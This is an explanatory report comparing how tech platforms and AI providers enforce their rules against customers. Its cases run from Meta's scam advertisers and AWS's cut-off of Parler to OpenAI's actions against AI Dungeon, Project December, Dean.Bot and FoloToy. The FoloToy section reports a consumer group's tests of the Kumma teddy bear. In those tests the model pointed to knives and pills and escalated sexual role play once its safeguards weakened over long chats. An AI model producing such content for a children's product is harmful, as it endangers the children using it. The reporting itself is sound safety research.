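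However, Meta did not consider its two biggest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, a source of the fraud. Most of it came from small and medium-sized businesses that reached Meta through the agencies. Small advertisers could benefit from a large customer's protection by buying through its accounts. An AI provider could face a similar problem with a startup whose thousands of users share one account.

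In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Ten percentage points of its $18.4 billion in annual Chinese sales is about $1.8 billion. According to the documents, Meta paused the team's work after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, intervened, and later disbanded the team. The share had risen to 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had asked for more effort against scams everywhere, including in China.

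Meta automatically banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspects below that threshold more in its ad auctions. Such pricing, which Hua and Spier's model excludes, gives a platform more reason to keep harmful firms. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue overall. The policy may well have reduced harm, but it also let Meta offset part of the lost revenue by charging more to the scammers it kept.

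Meta says these leaked documents "present a selective view", and journalists chose which parts to quote. They are still better evidence of motive than a regulator's summary, because Meta's own staff gave revenue as their reason at the time. They don't prove that every company with the same incentives behaves the same way. A consultancy that Meta hired found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers than Meta and that Google checked identities more thoroughly, though both also depend heavily on advertising.

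### Amazon cut off WikiLeaks and Parler

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other businesses. On 1 December 2010, it stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing about 250,000 leaked American diplomatic cables three days earlier. The staff of Joe Lieberman, a US senator, had contacted Amazon the day before AWS stopped the hosting. Amazon denied acting because of a government inquiry. It cited terms that required customers to own the rights to their content and to avoid injuring anyone, and it doubted that WikiLeaks could have safely edited so many documents. No court ruled on whether this was Amazon's real reason, and the evidence is mainly the parties' public statements. WikiLeaks was a tiny account, so Amazon risked almost no revenue by dropping it to avoid a political scandal. WikiLeaks soon moved to hosts in Europe.

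Court records describe how AWS cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021. Parler had been an AWS customer since 2018 and claimed 15 million user accounts. AWS's acceptable use policy banned harmful and offensive content, and Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts, which included incitement to violence, broke that policy. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, Parler had a backlog of 26,000 posts that it acknowledged might encourage violence. AWS gave notice on 9 January and ended service the following night.

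AWS said it had raised its concerns repeatedly for several weeks before the suspension. Parler said it first heard of a material breach only hours before, and that AWS had seemed keen to expand their business together. Both accounts may be partly true, if AWS complained about particular posts but did not treat them as grounds for ending the contract until after the riot. AWS's rule had not changed, but the riot made being known as Parler's host much more damaging.

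Parler asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to order AWS to restore its service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused in the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to cure a material breach. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and a breach gave it that right. Anthropic's terms also combine a 30-day cure period with a power to suspend sooner. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a different contract, but it suggests that a startup in Parler's position should not expect a cure period to keep its service running.

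Parler also argued that AWS had cut it off for competitive reasons, to help Twitter, where users had posted similar material. The judge called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". AWS could not have suspended Twitter's posts because it did not host Twitter's main service, though the two had announced a deal in December 2020. The case therefore didn't test whether AWS would have treated a more valuable customer the same way. Parler said that it faced extinction, but the judge noted that it had admitted money could compensate for much of the harm. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host such content.

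*Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that Parler was relying on a Russian-owned service for a minimal website at the time of the ruling. Parler returned properly in February with a smaller American host, after the cut-off had interrupted it for about five weeks.

Apple obtained more changes from Parler than AWS did. On 8 January, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for better moderation, and it removed the app the next day. Apple readmitted Parler in the spring, after the company agreed to hide some hateful posts from people using the iPhone app. Parler could find another host but had no other way into the App Store, so Apple's ban gave it a reason to change its moderation that AWS's ban did not.

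### Microsoft's customer breached a rule out of sight

Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its cloud service, Azure, for mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025 reporters alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was doing so. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, states that the unit used a data centre in the Netherlands to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls, totalling as much as 8,000 terabytes. The project began after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander.

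In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms, after interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm to gather facts. The Guardian published more specific allegations on 6 August. Microsoft ordered a second review nine days later, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

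Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content in this type of investigation, so the investigators did not open the customer's files and relied on the company's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that these records contained evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. He thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

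The privacy commitment explains only part of the failure, though. The second review also covered business information that Microsoft could have examined in the spring. And according to the Guardian, Microsoft and Unit 8200 had worked together on the plan to move intelligence material into Azure. If so, some Microsoft employees knew enough to ask questions before the first recording arrived. Microsoft seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company is improving its checks on national security work before signing contracts. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also describes a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

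The sanction was narrow and probably late. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, and it still supplies the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity and translation. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. If they are right, the surveillance data was gone before Microsoft stopped supplying the service, which weakens Lawfare's description of the episode as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance.

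The evidence comes from intelligence sources who spoke to journalists and from Microsoft's account of its own conduct. Covington & Burling, the law firm that investigated, confirmed only parts of the reporting. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that nobody examined the data's contents and that the final report omits staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

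### Do large customers earn their patience?

| Platform and customer | Customer's importance | How long the breach lasted | Response | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Uber | Very popular app, no commission on rides | Months | Private demand to stop | Press account |
| Apple and Facebook | Among the most popular apps on the iPhone | About three years | Lost its in-house apps for under two days | Press report, confirmed by Apple |
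| Facebook and app developers | Varied | Varied | Penalties depended partly on financial value | Regulator's allegations, settled |
| Meta and large advertisers | Major source of revenue | Often unclear | Higher prices and up to 500 strikes or more | Leaked documents, disputed by Meta |
| AWS and WikiLeaks | Tiny account | Days | Complete cut-off | Public statements |
| AWS and Parler | Small account, 15 million users | At least weeks, according to AWS | Complete cut-off after about a day's notice | Court record |
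| Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry | Government client | Perhaps as long as four years | Some services disabled | Company's account and press reports |

The two small accounts in this comparison lost everything within days, while the important customers got private warnings, partial bans or higher prices. An obvious innocent explanation is that large customers are better at fixing faults and that cutting them off hurts more people.

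This explanation works fairly well for Apple. Uber stopped when Cook told it to, so removing the app would have cut off riders and drivers without protecting anyone further. Apple's ban on Facebook's in-house apps also avoided disrupting the public. But Facebook did not reliably fix its faults. In August 2018 it withdrew another data-collecting app, Onavo Protect, from the App Store after Apple objected, then kept distributing the research app through its enterprise certificate for five more months.

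A large advertiser will collect more strikes than a small one even if it is no worse, because it runs more advertisements. Meta's 500 strikes therefore do not prove that it was more lenient with large advertisers. If Meta flags 8 of a small advertiser's 100 advertisements and 500 of a large one's 10,000, the rates are 8% and 5%, so blocking both at those points would be stricter on the large one. Reuters' reports do not include the numbers of advertisements needed to compare the actual rates. But volume cannot explain how Meta treated Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's advertisements broke the rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when.

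The risk of harming users cannot explain Meta's patience with suspected scam advertisers either, because users are better off not seeing scam advertisements. A mistaken ban can hurt an honest business, which is a good reason to have a person check the decision. But Meta could have paused the suspect advertisements during the check. By letting them run, it left users exposed to possible scams.

The customers that brought in the most revenue were not always those with the most users, and cases where the two differed help show which mattered more to the platforms. In 2013 Facebook proposed to base apps' access to data on their advertising spending, so a popular app that bought no advertisements would have lost access while a less popular one that spent heavily could have kept it. Parler had millions of users, but they did not protect it, and it can have been only a tiny part of AWS's $45 billion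 in sales for 2020. Meta was patient with the Chinese agencies, which brought it billions of dollars but had no comparable user base. Parler's case followed a deadly riot, so AWS might have acted just as swiftly if Parler had spent more. Together, though, these cases fit an explanation based on revenue better than one based on concern for users.

Publicity made a difference even for large customers. Apple revoked Facebook's certificate a day after a news report, and Microsoft found evidence of a breach only after a newspaper had told it what to look for. In a platform's calculation, publicity raises both the chance that a customer's breach will harm the platform and the damage if it does. The audit research also suggested that publicity matters. But the pattern arises partly because outsiders mostly learn about the cases that are publicized. Uber's breach stayed private for two years, and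 platforms may have settled many others privately.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Apple had more power over the apps in its App Store than an AI provider has over startups. In 2015 Apple controlled the only practical route to iPhone users, so Uber could not have reached them another way. A startup can, with some work, switch to another AI model and keep its users. Parler's loss of its host is a closer comparison, because a company can also change hosts without losing its users. Parler still needed weeks to replace its host, and searching at the height of a national scandal made this harder.

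AI providers can also enforce their rules more precisely than cloud companies. Microsoft could disable a subscription, but it would have had to inspect the recordings a customer stored to reject some and accept others. An AI model can refuse a single request while the startup's account stays open. This makes it easier for a provider to act against a valuable customer, because it can stop part of the harm without threatening the relationship. But this works only if the harm is recognisable in the request. Under zero data retention, a provider reviewing a customer's past use may have only billing records and outsiders' reports to rely on, as Microsoft did.

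Another difference is that an AI provider's own model writes the harmful answer, whereas Parler's users wrote the posts that AWS hosted and scammers made the ads that Meta displayed. US law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is doubtful that this protection extends to text that a company's own model generates. AI providers may therefore have more to fear from a policy breach than the older platforms did, which should make them stricter than those platforms' record suggests.

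AI providers' costs also differ from Meta's. Meta spends almost nothing to show one more advertisement, so nearly every paying advertiser is worth keeping. Each request to an AI model uses expensive computing power, so a provider can lose money on a startup it subsidises. The platform cases are therefore a poor guide to whether AI providers enforce their policies differently for subsidised customers.

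Finally, Meta had far less to lose from any one customer than an AI provider might. Its two largest advertisers, Shein and Temu, together spent an average of $17 million a day on its platforms. Over a year that would be about $6 billion, or roughly 4% of its 2024 revenue. Meta was lenient towards the agencies because a group of eleven together sold most of its advertising in China. A provider that earned a tenth of its revenue from one customer would have a stronger reason to be lenient with that customer than Meta had with any single advertiser.

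## What have model providers done when a startup's product broke a safety rule?

Few cases are public in which a model provider disciplined a small company over safety, and nearly all of them involve OpenAI. Between 2021 and 2025, OpenAI made one startup filter its product and cut off three other small developers. In three of these four cases, OpenAI acted after a newspaper or campaign group had drawn attention to the product. Three of the four products continued after the dispute, and at least two of them later ran on other models.

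### AI Dungeon and Project December

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what they want to do and an AI model writes what happens next. Its maker, the Utah startup Latitude, began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in July 2020 and was soon one of the best-known companies building on it. About nine months later, a new OpenAI monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. Tom Simonite reported in Wired in May 2021 that OpenAI had told Latitude to act immediately.

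Latitude introduced a filter in late April. It blocked innocent phrases, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and players were angry to learn that Latitude's staff might read private stories the filter had flagged. But OpenAI did not object to the game as a whole, so Latitude could comply and stay in business, and it kept its access.

Later that year, Latitude announced that it would use a model it ran itself for text that its own rules allowed but a supplier's prohibited. Sexual content involving children stayed banned on every model. For other material, OpenAI's policy still determined which model wrote the story, but no longer limited what players could read.

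Latitude then moved much of the game to a rival provider, AI21 Labs. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told CNBC in 2023 that the company had been spending nearly $200,000 a month in 2021 on OpenAI's models and Amazon's cloud, and that the move cut its costs. So OpenAI's rules may have had little to do with the move.

In 2020, independent game developer Jason Rohrer opened Project December, a site where visitors paid a few dollars to talk to a GPT-3 chatbot or design their own. In July 2021, the San Francisco Chronicle published a sympathetic article about a man who had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. The article brought in so many new users that Rohrer asked OpenAI for a higher usage limit. OpenAI's safety staff then reviewed what he was running.

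That September, Katyanna Quach reported in The Register that OpenAI had required Rohrer to stop users from designing their own chatbots, filter what the chatbots wrote, and install software to monitor conversations. He refused, arguing that the conversations were private and that adults could decide for themselves whether to have them. OpenAI ended his access with one day's notice, about six weeks after the Chronicle's article.

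Nobody had reported an injury. OpenAI was worried about what a chatbot with no fixed subject might say to a vulnerable person, which is reasonable for a site where people talk to imitations of the dead. Cutting off the site's access didn't remove that risk, because Rohrer switched to open models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's permission. Simulating the dead later became the site's main selling point.

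The two outcomes differ mostly in how much each developer had to give up to comply. Latitude had to block one kind of story, while Rohrer would have had to remove the feature that people came for. Demanding that he comply was sure to lose his business, which, by the earlier arithmetic, might lead a provider to tolerate a violation. But his small site brought in so little that OpenAI had almost nothing to lose, and the Chronicle's article had just drawn public attention to the site.

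### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, Delphi, a startup that makes chatbots imitating real people, built one of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Its client was We Deserve Better, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on an election independently of the candidate. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* reports that two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs founded the group and that the investor Bill Ackman gave it $1 million. Voters could talk to the chatbot, Dean.Bot, as if it were Phillips, but it carried a notice that it was an AI.

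OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, a few days after the bot appeared and four days before the New Hampshire primary. In a statement carried by The Tribune, OpenAI accused the developer of "knowingly violating" its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without consent. According to NY1 (2024), however, Delphi said it had mistakenly thought OpenAI's terms allowed the bot.

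OpenAI published no evidence that the developer had "knowingly" broken its policies, but a company building a candidate's chatbot for a campaign group could easily have found the rule against political campaigning. The notice that Dean.Bot was an AI might have countered a charge of deception, but the campaigning rule applied with or without it.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* attributes the suspension to a Washington Post story that had linked Ackman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the super PAC. GZERO Media noted that the group's leadership also included an early OpenAI employee. OpenAI has not confirmed that the story prompted it to act. If it did, OpenAI's connection to the super PAC hurt Delphi, because leaving the bot up would have looked like a favour to friends.

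News reports don't mention any warning to Delphi. A long period to fix the breach would have made little sense, since the primary would have been over before the deadline.

The bot went offline. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Delphi stayed in business and raised $16 million from investors the following year.

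### The teddy bear

FoloToy's case is the best documented because the American consumer group that found the breach, the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), published its tests and kept returning to the toy. PIRG publishes a toy safety report every November. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), it bought four toys with built-in chatbots and managed to test three. One was Kumma, a $99 bear from FoloToy, a Singapore company. A child presses a button in Kumma's paw and speaks, and the toy sends the words over the internet to an AI model and reads out the reply. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a website.

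When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes advised them to ask an adult. The other two toys, Curio's rocket and Miko's robot, deflected most such questions. Curio's rocket also seems to rely partly on OpenAI's technology. If so, the toymakers' own safeguards probably account for much of the difference.

When the researchers asked briefly about sex, drugs or violence, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. Its safeguards failed in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. When the researchers raised one sexual topic, Kumma explained it in growing detail and brought up others. It introduced teacher-student and parent-child role play, and asked which ideas would be the most fun to explore. OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards could weaken in long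 conversations.

These tests show what Kumma could do, but not how often it did so with children. Murray and colleagues concede that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times.

In one of the most widely quoted results, Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Because the answer came from another company's model, OpenAI could not address it by suspending FoloToy.

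Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in products for children. OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, which required customers to "keep minors safe". It also said it monitored its services for violations and offered tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools.

The report came out on 13 November 2025. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told PIRG, "I can confirm we've suspended this developer for violating our policies," according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. In a fuller statement to Fox Business, reported in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18 and said it monitors and enforces these rules for every developer.

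FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit. The audit took about a week. Before the end of November, with the Christmas season approaching, FoloToy put Kumma and the other toys back on sale and said it had strengthened its moderation and child-safety rules.

OpenAI acted quickly once the report was out, but it has never published what FoloToy would have had to do to regain access.

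### Which model did Kumma use afterwards?

When sales resumed, FoloToy's website let owners choose between two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore inferred that the suspension was already over, although neither company had answered his question about it.

In research for a report published in March 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. When PIRG asked OpenAI about this, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG left open the possibility that FoloToy's claim was false. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, a summary of the report, Landymore suggests that FoloToy may instead have opened a new account under another name, or may be running one of the models OpenAI lets anyone download. GPT-5.1 is not one of those models,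 so in that case the label on FoloToy's website would still be wrong. FoloToy could also have bought access through another company, though nobody has produced evidence of this.

OpenAI had not knowingly restored FoloToy's access as of March 2026. Nobody outside FoloToy has established which model Kumma has used since the suspension.

A new account would have been easy to open. When PIRG signed up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, it needed little more than an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic was the only provider that asked what PIRG planned to build and whether the product was for children. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a toy bear on each of three platforms, taking under fifteen minutes each time.

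Kumma itself became safer. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the bear no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light a match. (The article gives Kumma's original model as GPT-4o mini, but PIRG, which tested the bear, identified it as GPT-4o.) When PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

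It's hard to give the suspension all the credit, because other factors could each have been enough. FoloToy had also lost a week or more of sales and appeared in news reports around the world, and it may have switched to a better model.

### Other toys, and the shops that sold them

The most useful comparison with Kumma is a plastic rabbit made by Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, China. PIRG reported in December 2025 that the rabbit would also discuss sexual fetishes. Alilo advertised the toy as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's web domain. OpenAI said it was investigating.

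Alilo promised a rigorous review, but eleven months later PIRG's researchers again got sexually explicit answers from its rabbit, as well as directions to knives and bleach. OpenAI has announced no sanction against Alilo, and no other provider is known to have penalized it. FoloToy, which lost its access and stopped selling its toy, did fix it. Two toys can't prove that penalties work, and Alilo may simply be the less careful company, but the comparison suggests that public exposure alone doesn't always get a company to fix its product.

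OpenAI's answer about Alilo also suggests that a provider searching for a toymaker's traffic by web domain can miss a product whose requests arrive through someone else's account. Some toymakers may also be lying about which model they use. PIRG found more than twenty toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five as using Google's, even though Google bars developers from aiming its models at under-18s. Some of the advertisements misspelled the models' names or claimed to use both companies' models, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report. If even half of the claims are true, FoloToy was one of many toymakers using OpenAI's models, and the one OpenAI punished publicly after PIRG published its conversations.

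In late 2026, the most visible action against unsafe AI toys came from a retailer. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush rabbit sold on Amazon and eBay in Britain, and the toy gave sexualised replies to an adult speaking as a young child. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) reported on 6 November that Amazon was removing the toy after inquiries from his newspaper, Byline Times. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it required sellers to obey the law. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reported that by 4 December Amazon had withdrawn several AI toys aimed at children after further tests.

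A shop can remove a toy without knowing whose model it uses, which helps when the manufacturer's claims are unreliable. Removal also avoids the problem Rohrer's site posed, because a toymaker cannot get back on Amazon by switching models. The toymaker can still sell the toy elsewhere, as FoloToy does on its own website.

### Did outsiders find the breaches, and did small customers fare worse?

| Product | Who drew attention to it | Time running | Notice and demands | What became of it |
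|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon (2021) | OpenAI's monitoring | About nine months on GPT-3 | Told to act immediately; added a filter | Kept its access, later moved to other models |
| Project December (2021) | Newspaper feature, then the developer's own request | About a year | Weeks of discussion, then one day's notice; refused new controls | Continued on open models |
| Dean.Bot (2024) | Press coverage, reportedly | A few days | No warning reported | Went offline |
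| Kumma (2025) | Consumer group | Unclear | No warning reported; terms undisclosed | Back on sale within weeks, and safer; model unknown |
| Alilo's rabbit (2025–26) | Consumer group | Unclear | OpenAI said it was investigating | Failed a second test |

Outside attention came before OpenAI's action in every case except AI Dungeon. The connection between the attention and the action is strongest for Kumma, because OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day or so of PIRG's report. It is weaker for Project December, because the newspaper exposed no wrongdoing and Rohrer prompted the review by asking for more capacity.

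The first party to report a breach publicly also may not be the first to find it. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a hobbyist who had connected one of its models to a motorised rifle and posted videos of it online. OpenAI said that it had spotted the violation itself and told the developer to stop before journalists asked about it. That may well be true, but the videos were already spreading, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's systems detected the violation or its staff saw the videos on social media.

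Kumma's long conversations are harder for OpenAI to explain. The bear's explicit replies came from OpenAI's own model, and some of the conversations lasted up to an hour. OpenAI's monitoring led to no publicly known action against FoloToy before PIRG published. In OpenAI's defence, very few such conversations may have happened outside PIRG's tests, and discussing sexual practices is not a violation when the user is an adult. But a toymaker normally sends a model instructions describing its character. If FoloToy mentioned a children's toy in its instructions, OpenAI had the information it needed to recognise the problem.

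Smaller customers don't appear to have been cut off faster by OpenAI in these cases. Rohrer was working almost alone, yet OpenAI spent weeks in discussion with him and listed changes that would have let him stay. Delphi and FoloToy were proper companies, and OpenAI suspended them within days of the publicity, with no public sign of a negotiation. The kind of harm may explain the difference better than size does. Delphi's case involved an election four days away and FoloToy's involved sexual conversations with a children's toy, while Rohrer's Project December presented a less urgent risk to adults who had chosen to use it. OpenAI also had far fewer customers in 2021, when it dealt with Rohrer, and could more easily spend time on one of them.

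Latitude, the largest customer of the four, got the mildest treatment. Its game had more than a million monthly players and its spending was probably significant to OpenAI at the time, which fits the prediction that providers are patient with valuable customers. But the remedy also suited the breach, because a filter could remove the worst stories and leave the rest of the game alone. Ending Latitude's access would have punished many players who had done nothing wrong.

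None of the four was large by the standards of OpenAI's business today, so the comparison cannot show how OpenAI would treat a bank or a big software company. Toys may eventually provide a better test. OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2025 with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and after FoloToy's suspension Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel for the same kind of failure. According to Harding, Mattel plans to start with products for families and older buyers, so the first comparison may not involve a toy for small children.

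### The cases nobody hears about

A count of public cases is bound to exaggerate the share of breaches that outsiders find. Suppose that in a hypothetical year, a provider's own monitoring leads it to discipline 200 startups, and two of those cases become public. Outsiders expose ten more products, and the provider disciplines those startups too. The public would see ten cases that began with outsiders and two that began with monitoring, even though monitoring found twenty times as many breaches. Nobody outside the providers can supply the real numbers, and the totals of banned accounts that some providers publish don't show how each breach was found.

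The gap in the public record matters even more for large customers. If a provider privately warns one and the customer changes its product, neither has any reason to announce it. Apple's warning to Uber, for instance, stayed secret for two years. Small companies can settle matters quietly too, but they are less likely to have a contact at the provider who will call before suspending the account. The missing cases therefore probably include many in which large customers got more time, though they could also include some in which a provider was strict with a large customer.

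Campaigners and reporters also test the products they can get. PIRG could buy Kumma for $99 and talk to it for an hour, and anyone with a web browser could try Dean.Bot. Nobody outside a bank can test the software it uses to assess loans, and rejected applicants may never learn that a model was involved. Breaches in such products are the least likely to reach a newspaper, so the provider's own monitoring may be the only way to find them.

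## Does subsidised access change which rules are enforced?

Cheap access gives providers a reason to police how much their customers use, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all did so in 2026. Cost and computing capacity explain their restrictions on subscriptions better than safety does. There is no public evidence that subsidies make providers more lenient about safety breaches, but outsiders can rarely tell which customers are subsidised, so they would probably miss any such leniency.

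### Who pays for cheap access?

When a startup applies for credits, the company running the programme adds a balance to the startup's account. Each request draws on that balance until it runs out or expires. Cloud companies run some of the largest programmes. In 2024, Google offered AI startups with early-stage investor funding up to $350,000 in cloud credits over two years. That April, Amazon began letting startups spend its credits on other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

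When a startup uses Amazon credits to pay for Claude, Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but Amazon may bear the cost, depending on its contract with Anthropic. If it does, Anthropic earns its usual income from the startup's usage and has no subsidy to protect. Amazon then has a reason to watch the startup's spending, but it didn't write the safety rules.

Some startups also get investment through a provider. The OpenAI Startup Fund began in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other outside investors. Anthropic and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures launched a $100 million fund in 2024. Menlo supplied the money, and Anthropic offered each startup $25,000 in credits. The providers therefore risked less of their own money than the funds' names suggest.

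A provider that owned part of a startup would lose more by cutting it off. For example, a hypothetical 5% stake in a startup worth $100 million would be worth $5 million, a hundred times the future profit listed for the small startup in the earlier table. The provider might then treat a small customer as patiently as a large one, though there is no public case to test this against.

Providers give volume discounts to customers that use a lot or promise to. They normally still profit from these customers, so they have no reason to discourage heavy use. But flat-rate subscribers pay the same each month however much of their allowance they use, and the heaviest users can cost the provider more than they pay.

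Startups mostly build their products on the API, where they pay for each token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes). Subscriptions matter to them mainly when they make tools for developers. Some toolmakers let users connect their own Claude or ChatGPT subscriptions, so the toolmakers pay nothing for the model. Their products then depend on a discount that the provider gives to those users.

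### What a heavy user costs

In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to Agentic AI Handbook's *Claude Code Subscriptions, Bans & Codex Comparison*. Suppose a developer on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan runs an agent that reads 10 million tokens a day and writes half a million, and suppose the plan's limits allow this. At metered prices, the reading would cost $50 a day and the writing $12.50. Over 30 days that comes to $1,875, more than nine times the price of the plan.

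Agents often reread the same text, and providers charge much less for repeated text. If nine-tenths of what the agent read were repeats billed at a tenth of the usual price, the metered bill would fall to $660, which is still over three times the price of the plan.

The provider loses less than the gap between the plan and the metered price, because metered prices include a profit. If serving the model costs 40% of the metered price, the developer without repeats costs Anthropic $750 a month and loses it $550. A light user whose requests would have cost $50 at metered prices costs Anthropic $20 and earns it $180. The plan then makes money overall as long as fewer than about one in four subscribers are heavy users. Agents threaten that balance because they can run unattended all night.

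OpenAI's plans also undercut its metered prices. Manifest, a software vendor, says a $20 ChatGPT plan provides about $100 to $200 worth of tokens, and attributes the estimate to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's dispute over outside tools

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer with whichever model they connect. Until April 2026, users could connect it to a Claude subscription, and its work counted towards the plan's ordinary limits. The Next Web (2026) described this as a "quiet subsidy" that had made Claude the favourite model among users of open-source agents.

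Google had already acted against subscribers who used OpenClaw. One of them complained on Google's developer forum, in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, that paying customers of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had lost access without warning and that Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the same thing. Google reportedly banned hundreds of subscribers for "malicious use" that slowed the service for others. The harm Google described was a shortage of capacity, although "malicious use" sounds like a safety violation.

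Anthropic changed the price instead of banning anyone. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of its coding tool Claude Code, announced on X that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools, and the change took effect the next day. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quoted an email telling subscribers that such tools would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription". Extra usage is a pay-as-you-go charge. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) noted that users could also keep running the same tools on the same models through the API.

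Anthropic said it made the change because demand had become unsustainable. It gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. This was little compensation for some users, whose monthly costs could rise by up to 50 times, according to The Next Web. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, two months earlier, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Other subscribers also questioned both the cost and Anthropic's explanation.

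In mid-May, Anthropic offered a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated use, worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on their plan. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile using the dispute to attract Anthropic's heaviest users to its coding agent, Codex.

The credit was less generous than it looked. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* noted that automated use had previously counted towards "heavily subsidized" limits, whereas the credit would be spent at full API prices. Without the discount for repeats, the agent in the example above would use up the $200 credit in just over three days.

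The separate credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to a notice on Anthropic's help page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, automated use and outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". On 7 October, six months after trying to end the subsidy, Anthropic added free monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans without reducing subscribers' existing allowances. The help-page notice doesn't mention OpenClaw, though, and its wording is hard to reconcile with the April email, so it is unclear whether the April restriction still applies to that tool.

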